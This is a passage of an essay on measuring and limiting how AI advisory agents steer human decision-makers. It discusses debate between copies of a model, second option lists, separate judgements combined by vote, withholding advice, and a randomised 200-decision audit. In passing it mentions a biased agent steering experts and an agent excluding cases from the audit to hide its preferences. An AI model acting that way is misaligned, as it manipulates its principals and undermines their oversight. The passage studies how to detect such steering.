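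I. M. Destler replied the same year that the system had limits and drawbacks. Some of the difficulties follow from George's own conditions, because a president has little time and a large department can usually bring more staff and information to an argument than a small one. Advocates may also agree on a compromise before the meeting, which would leave the president with one proposal again. The custodian has power too, because he decides which options deserve an advocate. Kissinger held that position under Nixon and had strong views about policy.

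When two copies of the same model debate, neither has the advantage of more staff, since they have equal ability and can argue at any hour. But the copies will probably overlook the same options, which is less likely with officials from different departments because they know different things. In the experiments above, the researchers also fixed the two answers in advance, so no debater could propose a third.

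### A second list of options

The principal can look for missing options by having someone else draw up a list without seeing the agent's. The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many options both missed. Suppose the agent lists six options for the bridge and an outside engineer lists five, with three appearing on both lists. The engineer found half of the agent's options. If the engineer also found half of all the options, there are ten in total. The two lists contain eight different options, so about two are still missing.

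Biologists use the same method to count animals they can't all catch. The method assumes the two sources find options independently. If both engineers trained at the same school, or both lists come from similar AI models, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Two identical lists would suggest that nothing was missing, even if both left out closure.

Producing a second list takes about as much work as producing the first, so an organisation might ask for one in only a random sample of cases. It could then count how often the principal chooses an option that her usual agent left out. If she never does, the agent's omissions probably don't matter much to her, provided the second source is really different.

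### Combining separate judgements

The principal could also judge the case without ever seeing the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with existing data on more than 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements about fake videos.

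In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. Most of the gain came from cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. People adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, whereas a second person working alone reached the same answer as the AI 71% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advice. People who were right at first rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but a second person sided with the first against the AI only 47% of the time. This was because cases that were difficult for the AI tended to be difficult for people too. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Since this was a simulation,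 it couldn't show whether people decide differently when they know they are breaking a tie.

Separate judgements stop the AI from persuading anyone, but its vote still has influence. The outcome is in effect a majority vote of three, so the AI decides it whenever the two people disagree. The steering effect therefore equals the rate at which two people working alone disagree. For two evenly balanced options, this could be 50 points, not far below the 72 points among Anthropic's analysts.

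The difference is that everyone can know in advance how much weight the AI has. A principal who accepts the procedure has delegated part of the decision on clear terms, but she has also agreed that a colleague and the AI can together outvote her. A minister who must answer to parliament for the decision may be unwilling or unable to agree to that.

### Withholding some recommendations

An agent that sometimes withholds advice forces the principal to decide alone, which might keep her in practice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how withholding advice affects later decisions. Their 455 participants made eight choices about personal finance, answering each time before the AI responded. The AI withheld its advice from one group on two randomly chosen tasks and always advised the other group. Both groups received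 advice on the last two tasks, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as expert (top 30%) | 38% switched | 53% switched |
| Everyone else | 73% switched | 68% switched |

Withholding advice thus made the self-described experts more likely to accept later advice. Acceptance dropped slightly among the others, but that could have been chance. The experts also reported less mental effort. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell over the session if the AI always gave advice but held steady if it sometimes withheld it. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts tire of weighing one recommendation after another.

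This may be a good result, since the advice was always sound and the experts' final answers seem to have become more accurate. But someone who introduced silence to make principals more independent would want the opposite. If the agent were biased, occasional silence could make experts easier to steer.

Withholding the agent's recommendation at random is more useful for measurement. If the agent does this on a tenth of decisions, those decisions show what the principal chooses from the same options when she isn't told which to prefer. The drawback is that she may get some of those decisions wrong without the agent's help.

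### An audit of 200 decisions

An organisation can also measure the steering effect on its own principals, by varying what the agent recommends when two options are about equally good. One version would work like this:

- Two people who know the subject confirm, independently of the agent, that both options are defensible.
- The agent writes the best honest case for each option and notes which one it prefers. Call that option A and the other B.
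- A coin flip decides which option the agent recommends to the principal.
- After 200 decisions, the organisation compares how often she chose A when the agent recommended A with how often she chose it when the agent recommended B.

With 100 decisions in each group and choices near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 14 percentage points. Suppose the principal chose A in 86 of the 100 decisions where the agent recommended A, and in 30 of the 100 where it recommended B. The steering effect would be 56 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The margin is smaller here because the choices are less evenly split.

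An audit of this size would easily detect an effect as large as the one among Anthropic's analysts, but it could miss a small one. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 20 points. Halving the margin of error would take 800 decisions. The margin also assumes that the decisions are independent. If they come in groups of four from 50 projects, as the analysts' choices did, the audit may contain much less information than 200 independent decisions would.

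A second coin flip could decide which option appears first on the page. Each flip would divide the same 200 decisions in half, so the organisation could measure the effects of order and of recommendation together, with about the same margin of error for each.

#### Asking her to decide again

The steering effect doesn't measure whether the principal would endorse the results. To test that, the organisation could show her a random sample of 60 decisions again a few months later, with both cases side by side and no recommendation or reminder of her earlier choice. Some of her answers would change simply because the options are close, so she should go through the sample twice, some weeks apart.

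Suppose her two blind choices agree in 54 of the 60 cases. She seems to have real preferences between most of these options, even though experts consider both defensible. If her original decision went against that preference in 15 of the 54 cases, or 28%, the agent has probably left her worse off. The 28% is half of the 56-point steering effect, as expected when a coin flip determines the recommendation. If her two blind choices agree only about half the time, the options were ties for her, and following the agent did her little harm.

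The test may understate the problem, because she might remember the agent's original arguments. Having a colleague make the blind choices would avoid this, but would measure the colleague's preferences instead of hers.

#### Why near ties, and who has to agree

Near ties are the right cases to randomise because the agent can recommend either option without knowingly giving bad advice. An organisation can't reasonably tell an agent to recommend an unsafe bridge to test whether the minister notices. Wolczynski and colleagues used a similar design, in which each financial problem had two good answers and the AI could recommend either.

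The results of an audit of near ties don't apply to all the principal's decisions, because she may follow the agent on near ties and still refuse a clearly bad proposal. The agent must not choose which decisions enter the audit, since it could leave out those where its preferences are strongest. If two experts share a mistaken habit, they may call a bad option defensible, and the audit would then randomise between it and a good one.

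The principal should agree to the audit beforehand. She needs to know that a coin toss will decide some recommendations, though not which ones. Otherwise, the organisation is misleading her about the advice to find out whether someone else is misleading her. Experiments often withhold this information. Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial, but it withheld advice at random. Unlike a paid participant, a minister is responsible for the outcome.

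A principal who knows about the audit may become more careful, which would make the steering effect look smaller than it usually is. Spreading the 200 decisions over a year, among many that aren't part of the audit, would reduce this problem. The audit may also need to take into account people who never agreed to take part. While a coin flip between two databases mostly affects the company, one between two job applicants also affects the applicants.

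Afterwards, someone other than the agent should show her the results in private and ask whether she wants to continue as before. She might say she is happy to follow the agent on close calls because they aren't worth her time. If she instead asks to see both cases side by side from now on, she probably hadn't agreed to the influence the audit found.
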